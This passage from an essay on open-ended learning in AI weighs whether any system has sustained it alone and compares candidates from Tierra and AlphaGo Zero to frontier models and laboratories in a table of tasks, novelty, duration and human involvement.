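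The argument for answering no is that artificial systems haven't sustained open-ended learning on their own, because in every example people still supply something the process can't yet do without. In mathematics, people mostly supplied the questions. Answering a famous question shows great ability, but an open-ended learner must also find new questions once the famous ones run out. The models may well be able to do this, but the achievements described here don't show it. Evidence would be a long series of problems posed by models, in which solving the earlier ones made the later ones possible and experts found the results worthwhile.

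Present evidence favors answering no for any system that runs by itself, including a single frontier model. A limited yes is fair for laboratories, because they have sustained learning for years with a growing contribution from AI, though not without people. AI and people together have continued a process that was already open-ended, and AI has sped up at least the mathematical part of it.

The table compares the candidates on the five questions.

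| Candidate | Who supplies the tasks | What counts as new | How long it went on | What stopped it | Human intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tierra | Competing programs | New ways to copy or exploit others | Hundreds of millions of instructions | Few new kinds of behaviour | None after the first program |
| Avida (2003 experiment) | Researchers, with nine logic functions | A function not computed before | 50 populations of 3,600 programs | Fixed list of rewards | None during runs |
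| Geb | Competing agents | New components that last | Limited test runs | Complexity grows only logarithmically | Enlarging the world and the neural networks |
| AlphaGo Zero | Copies of itself | Stronger play, as judged by experts | 40 days, 29 million games | End of the run; perfect play is the final limit | Rules of Go only |
| AdA | Software, from 25 billion variants | Abilities on unfamiliar tasks | About a month | Limited tasks and network size | Design of the world and its rules |
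| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers, with coding benchmarks | Changed agents that still work | 80 steps, about two weeks | End of the run | Benchmarks, archive rules and safety checks |
| The AI Scientist | The system, within a chosen area | Ideas not found in the literature | One project at a time | Completion of each paper | Choice of area and of papers to submit |
| TerraLingua | Survival and the agents themselves | Texts unlike earlier ones | 1,671 steps on average, at most 3,000 | Extinction or the time limit | None during runs |
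| One frontier model in 2026 | Mostly people | Results new to experts | About three hours per mathematical result | End of the attempt; weights stay fixed | Often a single prompt |
| A laboratory and its models | Staff, with growing help from AI | Abilities that earlier models lacked | Years so far | Nothing yet | Continuous supervision |
| AI and people together | Both, though people posed the famous problems | Results that people or models can build on | A continuation of human culture | Nothing yet | People are part of the learner |
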